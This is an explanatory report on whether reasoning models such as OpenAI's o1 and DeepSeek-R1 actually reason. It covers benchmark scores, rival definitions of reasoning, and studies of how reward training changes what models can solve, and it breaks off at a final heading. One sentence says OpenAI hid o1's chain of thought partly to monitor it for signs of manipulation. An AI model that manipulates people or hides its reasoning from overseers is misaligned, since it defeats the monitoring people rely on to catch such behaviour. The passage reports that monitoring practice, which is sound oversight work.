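# Do reasoning models reason? From OpenAI's o1 to the AGI claims of 2026

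## What o1 is and what was claimed for it

OpenAI o1 is a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to generate text. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced o1 on 12 September 2024. Earlier language models could write out their working, often because a user asked them to. OpenAI trained o1 to do so routinely and at length before answering, and it scored far higher than the company's previous model on hard exams in mathematics, programming and science. It was the first of what the industry now calls reasoning models. Researchers had already argued for years over whether language models reason at all. Coverage of o1, some of it describing "human-like" reasoning, brought that argument to a much wider public.

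### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. "Cat" is usually one token, "unbelievably" may be three, and the number 96745982 might be split into 967, 459 and 82. In next-token prediction, the model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software adds one of the likelier tokens to the text, and the calculation repeats. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, a review from the week after o1's release, gives a simple example. The characters "2+2=" are very often followed by "4" in the training text, so the model learns to put a "4" there.

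One run of this calculation is called a forward pass. The network is a stack of layers. Numbers representing the text enter at the bottom, each layer transforms them, and the top layer's output gives the probabilities for a single token. A standard network uses the same number of layers for every question, whether it is 2+2 or the product of two eight-digit numbers. The model therefore can't use a deeper forward pass for a hard question, but it can run more of them.

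A chain of thought, the text a model writes between the question and its answer, gives the model more forward passes. Understanding AI uses the example of 2+5+4+5−12+7−5, a sum that probably appears nowhere in the training text. A model that must put the result straight after the equals sign has one forward pass in which to find it. If it first writes "2+5=7", then "7+4=11", and so on down to "11−5=6", each step is a small sum of a familiar kind, and later forward passes can use the results already written.

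In 2022, two years before o1, researchers noticed that models answered simple logic and mathematics problems better if the user supplied examples of written-out reasoning or just asked them to "think step by step" (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026). OpenAI's contribution was to train o1 to reason this way without being prompted.

The evidence that it worked came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers and a scoring rule, used to compare models. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam for strong high-school students, is a convenient benchmark because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark it. Scores lose their meaning if the test questions, or close copies of them, are in the model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. For example, a model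 trained on a forum where someone had posted an AIME problem and its solution may give the right answer without solving the problem. OpenAI used the 2024 exams, which were less than a year old when o1 came out. This reduces the risk of contamination but doesn't eliminate it.

### The release of 12 September 2024

That day OpenAI released o1-preview, which was an early version of o1, and o1-mini, which was smaller, 80% cheaper and good at programming. Most of the scores in the announcement were for the full o1, which followed in December. In its product announcement, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the new models spend more time thinking before they respond, "much like a person would", and it restarted its model numbering at 1 to mark the break with its earlier models.

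The latest model in that earlier line was GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from May 2024. GPT-4o could also write out steps on a hard problem, but its chains were shorter and it seldom abandoned a bad start. Understanding AI gave both models a seating puzzle with fifteen wedding guests, five tables and a list of people who would not sit together. GPT-4o filled three tables in a way that left no valid seating for the other guests, then seated them at the last two anyway. o1 spent 35 seconds trying and discarding arrangements before giving a correct one. OpenAI attributed this kind of behaviour to reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever led to a good result.

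Users of o1 often waited half a minute or more for a reply. OpenAI hid the chain of thought and showed them only a summary, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor an unedited chain for signs of manipulation. The preview could not browse the web or accept files, and OpenAI expected GPT-4o to be more capable for many common uses. On the day of the release, Willison (2024) wrote in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that o1 brought major trade-offs in cost and performance and was not simply a step up from GPT-4o.

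OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presents the technical case for o1. It opens with two graphs that plot o1's accuracy on the AIME, with one attempt per problem, against computing power. The first graph varies the computing power used for training by reinforcement learning. The second varies the computing power used for "thinking" when the model is asked a question, which in practice means generating more tokens. Accuracy climbs steadily in both, but the computing power axes are logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computing power by roughly the same factor. The second graph still mattered a good deal commercially, because it meant that a company could get better answers from a finished model by paying for a longer chain of thought.

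The main scores, from OpenAI's appendix, were these:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common answer of 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces rating (percentile among human competitors) | 808 (11th) | 1,258 (62nd) | 1,673 (89th) |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt per question | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

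Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and rates entrants the way chess players are rated. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. OpenAI recruited people with doctorates to answer these questions and found that o1 was the first model to do better than they did. OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects". With one attempt per question, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics but by fewer than 8 in biology.

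Such scores depend heavily on how many attempts a model gets. With 1,000 attempts at each AIME problem, and a separately trained scoring function to choose among them, o1 reached 93%, which would have placed it among the top 500 students in the United States. The most widely repeated figure, however, was 83%. OpenAI's product announcement gave that score for "the reasoning model" and 13% for GPT-4o, but left out that these figures match the results of a vote among 64 attempts. The 83% was also for a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use yet. The model available to ChatGPT subscribers that September, o1-preview, had slightly less than a 50% chance of solving an AIME problem in one attempt, which was still nearly five times GPT-4o's rate.

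Outside figures do not all agree with OpenAI's. *o1-preview*, a results page from the research group Epoch AI, gives the model a GPQA Diamond score of 50%, about level with GPT-4o's 49% and 23 points below the score OpenAI reported. Prompts, settings and marking can all affect a score, but 23 points is a large gap to attribute to them. On mock AIME papers, the same page lists o1-preview at 31% and GPT-4o at 6%, so the jump in mathematics, at least, also appeared in testing outside OpenAI.

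### What people made of it

OpenAI's claims were narrower than the headlines. Metz (2024) was titled *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, but the article described a model that can perform "some human-like reasoning tasks". The headline of Das (2024), *OpenAI unveils new model called OpenAI o1 aka Strawberry*, said that OpenAI "claims it can reason like humans". Within days, GZERO Media (2024) asked whether "reasoning" was just a marketing term for more sophisticated pattern-matching.

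People who tried the model found it strong but oddly uneven. Every text puzzle that Understanding AI had used on earlier models was too easy for o1. But when given a street map described in words, with stretches of two roads closed to crossing traffic, o1 proposed a route that avoided the first closure but crossed the second. GPT-4o made the same mistake. In a chess position where White had just moved its queen to where either of two pawns could take it, GPT-4o found the capture, while o1-preview recommended taking a piece that was not on the board. Understanding AI's guess, which fits the result, was that GPT-4o was imitating the many chess games in its training text, while o1-preview tried to work out the position and lost track of it.

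The fullest early response from a researcher was Nouha Dziri's essay *Have o1 Models Cracked Human Reasoning?*, which appeared shortly after the release. Dziri studies how language models handle tasks made up of many small operations, and co-wrote *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper on the subject. Readers of that paper had been sending in questions for a year, and the essay addresses three of them: whether these models truly reason, whether this is artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people across most mental work), and whether the models really can't do simple arithmetic.

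On the first, Dziri declined to give a final verdict, though the essay calls the problem "far from solved". The models might have learned to reason as people do, or they might be mixing pattern recognition with some kind of reasoning. Dziri leaned towards the second view and objected that generating thousands of chains of thought and keeping the best-scoring one is brute force, which is not how people think. The essay labels its account of how o1 worked as speculation, and OpenAI's figures count against part of the objection. Extra attempts raised o1's AIME score, but it had already reached 74% with a single attempt at each problem.

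OpenAI did not claim AGI in either of its announcements. Dziri doubted that training on text alone could lead to AGI, arguing that most human knowledge has little to do with language, and expected that a human-level system would also have to learn from sensory input such as video.

On the arithmetic question, o1 gave the product of 96,745,982 and 93,678,239 as 9,066,591,470,043,979,798. The correct product is 9,062,993,224,085,698. The first three digits and the last two are right, but the answer is about a thousand times too large, an error that a rough estimate would have caught. Dziri took the correct digits at either end as a sign of shortcuts, since a model can often get those without carrying out the whole multiplication. However, in tests by the researcher Yuntian Deng, which Dziri reports, o1-mini multiplied numbers of up to nine digits with decent accuracy, while GPT-4o struggled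 beyond four.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A good mathematician may get an eight-digit multiplication wrong when doing it mentally, and a system could reason soundly about algebra but be useless at most of the work people do for a living. Better models did not settle the first question. Researchers asked about it by Quanta Magazine in the summer of 2026 agreed that reasoning models produce significant and accurate results, but still disagreed about how they do so.

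### Where o1 stands in December 2026

Later models have overtaken o1. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, o1-preview ranked second of 71 models at its release and now ranks 151st of 247. It scored 6 points above GPT-4o and is 39 below today's best model. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without o1's kind of training. The best scores are now 97% on GPQA Diamond and 100% on the mock AIME papers. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, a review of developments in 2025, reports that most new language models write a chain of thought without being told to. The testing organisation METR measures progress by time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the figure does not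 apply to work in general. The time horizon of o1-preview was about 20 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 27 hours for the best public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

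## What "reasoning" could mean for a language model

Whether language models reason is hard to settle, partly because people mean different things by the word. They can agree that a model which helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis writes the kind of text a reasoning person would write, and still disagree about whether it reasons. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) examined the definitions in influential papers on language models and found them unclear. A survey by Huang and Chang, for example, defines reasoning as thinking "in a logical and systematic way", then adds an informal kind that relies on intuition and experience. Together these cover almost anything a person does with a problem. Højer also noticed that researchers have come to say a model "reasons" if it writes out steps before its answer. By that definition, o1 reasons simply because OpenAI trained it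 to write steps, so people who disagree about whether it reasons must mean something else by the word.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

Logicians sort inferences by how the conclusion depends on the evidence. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, use the stock example of a wet lawn. Deduction applies a rule to a case. Rain wets the lawn and it rained last night, so the lawn got wet. If the premises are true, the conclusion can't be false. Induction goes from many cases to a rule. The lawn has been wet after every rainy night this year, so rain wets lawns. Abduction goes from an effect to a likely cause. The lawn is wet, so it probably rained. Someone may have run a sprinkler instead, so new evidence could overturn this conclusion. When a person compares several possible causes and accepts the one that best fits all the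 evidence, philosophers call it inference to the best explanation.

A mathematical proof consists of deductions, a medical diagnosis is mostly abduction, and finding the rule behind a few examples in a puzzle requires induction. A model could be good at one and poor at another, so a single verdict on whether it "reasons" would hide the difference.

### Definitions by result and by process

Some definitions look only at what a system achieves. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, says a system reasons if it regularly makes reasonably good inferences across many of the subjects people reason about, and does so by more than memorisation. He asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. The model replied that the table would tilt towards the short leg and the roll would move to the lower side. Rothschild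 deliberately sets a low standard, and concedes that the models of the time were weak at careful logic, mathematics and long arguments. The idea of judging machines by what they can do is old. Descartes thought in 1637 that no machine could give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it, and Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines think with a test of conversation.

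Evidence that models only copy would count against Rothschild's claim. Rothschild answers that a model can copy an answer only if the question and answer appear together in its training text, and that there isn't enough text in the world for this to be the usual case. This argument rules out exact copying as the usual explanation, but models might still adapt solutions they have memorised, which would work on familiar kinds of problem and fail on others.

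Some definitions try to close this gap by describing the process of reasoning. In her October 2024 essay *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes that reasoning often involves chaining several inferences together and that it requires abstraction. For example, someone who can reason about addition can solve 23+37 or any other sum, and can soon add in other number bases after learning about them.

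Højer suggests a way to measure part of this. It compares the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token before and after a change to the text that leaves its logic alone. The distance between the two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of tokens. The model is approximately invariant if this distance stays below some small number ε for every such change. Suppose a model gives "mammal" a probability of 98% after "All cats are mammals. Tom is a cat. So Tom is a", but only 90% when the first two sentences are swapped. The distance is then at least 0.08, although the argument is the same. A second number, δ, measures how far the model falls short of certainty when a rule of logic determines the next words. In this example, the shortfall is 0.02 in the original order and 0.10 in the swapped order.

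Højer does not think small values of ε and δ would show reasoning, because training rewards matching the statistics of text and does not enforce logic, and because a model is formally a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Højer therefore prefers the term "inference". But a pocket calculator also moves from one of finitely many states to the next, and it adds correctly, so the formal description can't settle whether a model reasons. Since no value of ε or δ would change Højer's conclusion, it is mainly a proposal about vocabulary, and the argument for it is less useful than the measure itself.

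### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a longtime automated planning researcher at Arizona State University, argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that language models do "universal approximate retrieval" rather than reasoning. Unlike a database, which returns stored records exactly, a language model rebuilds text word by word from the statistics of its training data, so it may blend many remembered texts and can't guarantee to reproduce any one of them. Kambhampati attributes both the models' creativity and their fabrications to this blending.

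Kambhampati compares testing a language model for reasoning to asking a famous interview question: why are manhole covers round? The first candidates to hear it had to work out an answer. Today a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions, and a language model's training data includes far more of them than any candidate has read. Kambhampati's group therefore looked for a way to make memory less useful without changing the logic of the problem. They gave GPT-4 planning problems from Blocks World, a standard exercise in stacking blocks, and about 30% of its plans were correct. When they disguised the names of the actions and objects, its performance fell sharply, while ordinary planning programs had no trouble. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and its scores are out of date, but the design is still good because changing the names should impair retrieval without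 affecting planning.

The account has since softened. In 2026 Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models fall somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. Their written steps help in the way that mumbling to yourself can jog your memory. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put this as an inequality. For a task T there may be some additional text A such that

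P(the model solves T when given T and A) > P(the model solves T when given T alone).

Reinforcement learning would then teach the model to generate a useful A for itself. The inequality doesn't require A to be a valid argument, or even readable. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) found that models trained on irrelevant steps did about as well as models trained on correct ones.

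A recent result in mathematics is hard to explain on this account. In May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points can lie exactly one unit apart. Nobody had written the answer down, so the model can't have retrieved it whole. Kambhampati can reply that models learn what solution steps look like and stitch them together into a result that someone then verifies. That may be true, but if every success counts as retrieval, the account predicts nothing unless it names something that stitching can't do. Kambhampati does say that models can follow a procedure for only a limited number of steps, because "most of the time they probably are not learning the algorithm". If a model followed a procedure for far more steps than it saw in training, with no loss of accuracy, that would be strong evidence against that claim.

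### The appearance of abduction

Floridi and colleagues argue that a language model appears to perform abduction but doesn't. In their example, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thickened engine oil, then adds that "based on your description" the battery is likeliest, though the user had described nothing except the cold. The model uses the phrase because people often end such advice that way, and its explanation is sound because many people have already given it. Philosophers of science distinguish finding a hypothesis from justifying it, and Floridi and colleagues credit models with only a version of finding one. They also describe "over-abduction", in which a model produces an explanation when a careful person would ask for more information.

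The paper replies to several objections. One is that GPT-4 has beaten people on some reasoning tests, but its training data may have included many similar items, and a small change of format can erase its advantage. Another is that newer models write out steps, but GPT-5.1 still generates its hidden scratchpad one token at a time.

Much of the paper's argument rests on the process being random, but one of its own examples shows how little follows from that. Jones wears a suit on exactly the days when a coin lands heads. His clothes look random to a colleague, though anyone who saw the coin could predict them perfectly. Likewise, the random choice among tokens doesn't show whether the calculation behind the probabilities weighed the evidence. The paper also attributes the GPT series' progress to scale and training data. This leaves out reinforcement learning, which gives training a target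 other than plausible text.

Their claim would be in doubt if a model changed its explanation when the evidence pointed away from the usual one. For example, if a model is told that the car's battery is a day old and the headlights are bright, it should still favour the battery if it repeats common explanations, and drop it if it weighs evidence. But such a result would count against their claim only if they accepted it as relevant, and they write that adding an "abduction engine" to future models would only reinforce their point.

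### Reasoning like a human, and being right for the right reason

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, takes the opposite view. When Quanta Magazine asked whether proof-checking software had helped produce the unit distance proof, he answered that "the model is reasoning like a human would", that people do not use such software when they reason, and that anyone can read the chain of thought. But OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. An orderly argument in that summary is good evidence about the proof but weaker evidence about how the model found it.

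Bubeck's claim may mean only that the model found the proof by writing text, without an outside checker. A full record of the run could confirm or refute that. The claim may also mean that each written step gives grounds for the next, as a person's steps do. If deleting or corrupting steps left the answer unchanged, that would count against this second reading. People match patterns too, so the comparison also depends on how people reason. Bubeck finds it more productive to talk about what the models can do.

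Mitchell wants "the right answer for the right reason, so you can trust these things". Mitchell doesn't object to all black boxes, and points to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structure, which works by statistical associations that nobody understands. The problem arises when people must rely on answers they can't check. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes "shortcut learning", in which a system picks up associations that happen to give correct answers on its training data, so a correct answer reached this way gives little reason to trust the next one.

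No observation could refute a demand, but errors can reveal whether a model meets it. Mitchell's 2024 essay describes a study by Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy that used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of two turns "jazz" into "lcbb". Four accounts of how a model does this predict different mistakes:

- If it follows an exact rule, it should score 100% at every shift.
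- If it follows the rule but sometimes slips, it should do worst near a shift of 13, which takes the most steps. (A shift of 25 is just one step backwards.)
- If it relies on memory, it should do best at 13, because people often use that shift to hide spoilers online.
- If it favours probable text, it should do best when the correct output is a likely sentence.

When it wrote out its steps, Anthropic's Claude 3.0 did well at very small and very large shifts and worse in between, except at 13, where its accuracy rose sharply. The researchers concluded that error-prone rule-following, memory and a preference for probable text all played a part. The models they tested are older than o1 and the task is narrow, but the pattern of errors let them separate these explanations, which an average score could not have done.

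### Wishful mnemonics

A name can help persuade people that a program has a mental ability. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained about programmers who called parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL. By using such a name, which he called a "wishful mnemonic", the programmer assumes what they ought to show. McDermott's remedy was to call the part G0034 and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. The essay site Read the Sequences quotes a similar example, in which a program seems to contain a little psychology because it includes IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the line becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), "which looks much more dubious".

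Mitchell extends the complaint to benchmarks. When machines outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, the result led to headlines that machines had surpassed people at understanding language. But the test measured a narrow version of that ability, and machines could raise their scores by using shortcuts.

Meaningless labels can also replace "reasoning model", "thinking" and "chain of thought". If we call o1 a G0034 model that writes a long G0035 before it answers, its lead over GPT-4o on the AIME is unchanged, but the claim that o1 thinks needs separate evidence. McDermott allowed that a programmer could be "proven innocent", so the warning is about the burden of proof, which can be met with evidence that doesn't use the disputed word. Sceptics have the same burden when they use "retrieval" and "mumbling", which are terms from human memory, and they need evidence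 that the model's calculation works that way.

### Two ends of one spectrum

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) argue in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* that retrieval and reasoning are ends of a spectrum, and that a model's position on it depends on how much earlier text it needs to choose the next token. People in this debate mostly treat the two as alternatives.

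If the last c tokens are always enough to continue from, we can draw a map called a de Bruijn graph. It has a point for every possible run of c tokens, and arrows from each run to the runs it can become when a token is added and the oldest is dropped. With two tokens, A and B, and c = 2, the points are AA, AB, BA and BB. From AB, adding A leads to BA and adding B leads to BB. A chain of thought is a route across this map from a problem to an answer.

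Learning the arrows takes far fewer examples than learning the routes. A simplified map might have 30 stages, with two points at each stage and arrows from both points to both points of the next stage. It would have only 116 arrows but 2³⁰ routes, which is more than a billion. Nadgir and colleagues count a route as covered when each of its arrows appears in some training example. They prove that if the examples are routes drawn at random, the expected number needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the routes is at most the number of arrows divided by ε. To cover 95% of the billion routes, 116/0.05 = 2,320 examples are enough on average. A model that has learned the arrows can combine them into routes it has never seen, which is what they mean by step-by-step reasoning. When the next token depends on a long stretch of earlier text, this advantage disappears and the model relies on resemblance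 to its examples.

The researchers tested this by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on equations such as −4(2x+13)+10 = −122. In one version of the training data, the solution gave the new equation after every operation: subtract 10 to get −4(2x+13) = −132, divide by −4 to get 2x+13 = 33, and so on to x = 10. Each line depends only on the line before it. Another version listed the operations without the equations, so the model had to produce the final 10 without writing down the intermediate results. The model that wrote out every equation got 97.3% of answers right. The one that only listed operations got 58.7%, hardly better than the 56.4% of a model that wrote no steps at all, and 16.6% of its correct answers followed incorrect steps. However, when the researchers inserted random operations into the solutions, the model that wrote out every equation did worse than the one that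 only listed operations, because it carried its errors forward.

Larger models show some of the same structure. The researchers limited Qwen3-14B to the question and the last 70 tokens of its own working on grade-school word problems, and it kept 75% of its usual accuracy. With 70 random tokens from its working instead, it kept none. On graduate-level science questions, it needed the last 900 tokens to keep 75%.

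The theory would be wrong if models that recorded no intermediate results handled long, new problems just as well as models that did. A more basic worry is that depending on recent text is not the same as reasoning. A person can recite a nursery rhyme by remembering only the last few words, and a proof may depend on a result from forty pages earlier. The paper does explain how a model can solve an unseen problem by combining fragments it has learned. This is close to Kambhampati's stitching, so the remaining disagreement between the two sides is about how reliably the fragments combine.

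### Four tests

The rival definitions require different evidence, so the next sections sort the evidence under four tests. The grouping and the names are this report's own.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Result test | Does the model get right answers on problems that need several inferences? |
| Procedure test | Does its method still work when the wording, numbers or problem size change? |
| Steps test | Do the written steps bring about the answer? |
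| Novelty test | Can the model work out rules or arguments it has not seen? |

Long addition shows how a system can pass a test of results but fail a test of procedure. To add 478 and 256, a pupil adds 8 and 6, writes 4 and carries 1, then adds 7, 5 and the carried 1, writes 3 and carries 1, and finishes with 4+2+1 = 7, which gives 734. A system that had stored all million sums of two numbers below 1,000 would pass the result test on any of them, but it would fail the procedure test at the first four-digit number. The machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux observes that someone who has memorised the sums of numbers below ten can go further only by mastering the logic of addition or memorising more.

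Another system might write out columns and carries but get its answer in some other way. We can test this by changing the first carry in its working from 1 to 0. If the system uses its working, its answer should change from 734 to 724. If the answer stays at 734, the system fails the steps test, even if its arithmetic is good.

A pocket calculator can add any two numbers that fit its display, so within that limit it passes the procedure test. A pupil who is told that in base 8 one carries at eight instead of ten can work out 47+25. Since 7 and 5 make one eight and four, the pupil writes 4, carries 1 and gets 74. An ordinary calculator can't take in the new rule and gives 72, so it fails the novelty test. The same pupil may make a mistake in one sum out of three and do badly on the result test, yet pass the steps test every time, because a wrong carry in the working produces a wrong answer.

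## How training by reward changes what a model can solve

OpenAI credited reinforcement learning with o1's ability to correct itself and change approach, but it has not published its training method. The best documented case of such training is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems with one attempt at each, compared with 74.4% for o1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1.

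### The training loop

Training begins with a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Companies usually continue with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. DeepSeek skipped this stage for an experimental model called R1-Zero, because its researchers suspected that human examples might keep the model from finding other methods. They instructed the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second, then ran this loop 10,400 times:

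1. Pick 32 problems in mathematics, programming or logic that a program can mark.
2. Have the model write 16 attempts at each problem. The attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random.
3. Give each attempt a reward. The marking program compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on test cases. Following the requested format also earns a reward.
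4. Adjust the network so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

This comes to about 5.3 million attempts. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable, or checkable, rewards.

To decide how strongly to reinforce an attempt, the algorithm compares it with the other attempts at the same problem and computes its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

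Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a wrong one −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage rises to +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 8 are right or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

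The algorithm keeps training stable in two ways. It limits the benefit of changing an attempt's probability in a single update, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy with a newer one every 400 steps.

The reward depends on the final answer, and the algorithm applies the same advantage to every token in the attempt. A pointless detour in a successful attempt therefore gets the same boost as the crucial step. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the method still favours sound reasoning on average, provided that sound chains of thought reach the right answer more often than flawed ones and the group of attempts is large. Suppose 20% of a model's chains are sound, and that sound chains give the right answer 90% of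 the time and flawed ones 10%. The average advantage is then +1.46 for a sound chain and −0.36 for a flawed one. But any chain that ends in the right answer gets +1.69, even if it is flawed. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can therefore reinforce bad reasoning where lucky answers are common.

During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Taking its most common answer over several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Its chains of thought also grew longer, although nobody had rewarded length, and it began to write "wait" and re-examine earlier steps. But the chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several stages that alternated between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning.

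### Counting attempts

R1-Zero's base model could already solve some AIME problems. The training might have taught it new methods, or it might only have made the model use its existing methods more reliably. A score based on one attempt per problem can't distinguish these, so researchers look at what happens when a model gets many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is

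pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If a model's chance of solving a problem on a single attempt (q) is 1%, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Training that raised q to 90% would look like a new ability in a test with one attempt, even though the model could usually find the answer before that training if given 256 attempts.

Training can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. For example, a base model might have a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems in one attempt. If training raises that chance to 90% on six of them and lowers it to zero on the other four, average pass@1 rises from 10% to 54%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 60%.

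Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The trained models were better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the originals caught up and usually overtook them. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it on competition problems that they had kept out of its training:

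| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Given many attempts, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems of AIME 2024. A version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as researchers then practised it, makes a model more efficient at finding solutions but does not give it new ways to reason. They attribute this to the number of possible texts, which is far too large to explore at random, so the model mostly tries what its base model already made likely and can only be rewarded for that. Distillation, in which a model trains on the written solutions of a stronger one, did raise the whole pass@k curve, presumably because it brings in solutions from outside.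 Yue and colleagues received a runner-up award for best paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

To say that a solution is "already in the base model" is meaningful in practice only if the model would produce it within a practical number of attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every permitted text some probability above zero. In that sense, even a correct proof of an unsolved conjecture is "in" every base model.

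### Right answers by luck

Wen and colleagues object that pass@k counts lucky answers, which become more likely with more attempts. Their stricter score counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. On pass@k, the 32-billion-parameter base model they tested caught up with its trained version, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter score, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is better evidence because that exam appeared after the base model's training data ended.

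Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read some of the solutions themselves. Among the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, they found at least one correct chain for five out of six, and four out of six for the trained model. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the test cases. But one of the chains they print as correct supports Wen and colleagues. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four items on a list. The base model first gets a negative number, notices that this is impossible and starts again, which shows that a model can correct itself without reinforcement learning. It then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 (the correct sum is 2,024), and 437 and 468 to get 805 (it should be 905). The two errors cancel, so the model still gets the right answer, 73.

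Wen and colleagues had too many chains to read by hand, so for the stricter score they used a language model with 8 billion parameters to mark each chain several times. That model had learned from a later version of R1, and it may favour chains written in a similar style. The model trained by reward showed no improvement on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems. The study still gives good reason to think that pass@k overrates base models on mathematics, but it doesn't explain the results in programming.

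### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually let a model solve problems that its base model can't. The chip company NVIDIA tried this with a small model (1.5 billion parameters) already trained on R1's solutions. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports a run of about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems. The researchers left out any problem that the model always or never solved at that point in training. Scores with one attempt per problem rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

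Wu and colleagues then checked models from the same series question by question, allowing thousands of attempts at most questions. One model solved 48 questions that its starting model had never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a model can miss a question it has a small probability of solving, but chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

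Their results varied widely from puzzle to puzzle. On a hard graph-colouring task, where the model must colour connected points differently, training raised the one-attempt score from 12% to 96%, although both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involved counting the legs of a list of animals, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the original model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the original 40%. On three other tasks, the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested, so training did extend what it could solve there. For someone who asks a question once and can't check the reply, going from 12% to 96% is a huge improvement, whether or not it counts as a new ability.

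Training for more steps has not removed the limit. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that gains shrank after thousands of steps, and that performance then stagnated or began to fall.

### Combining skills a model already has

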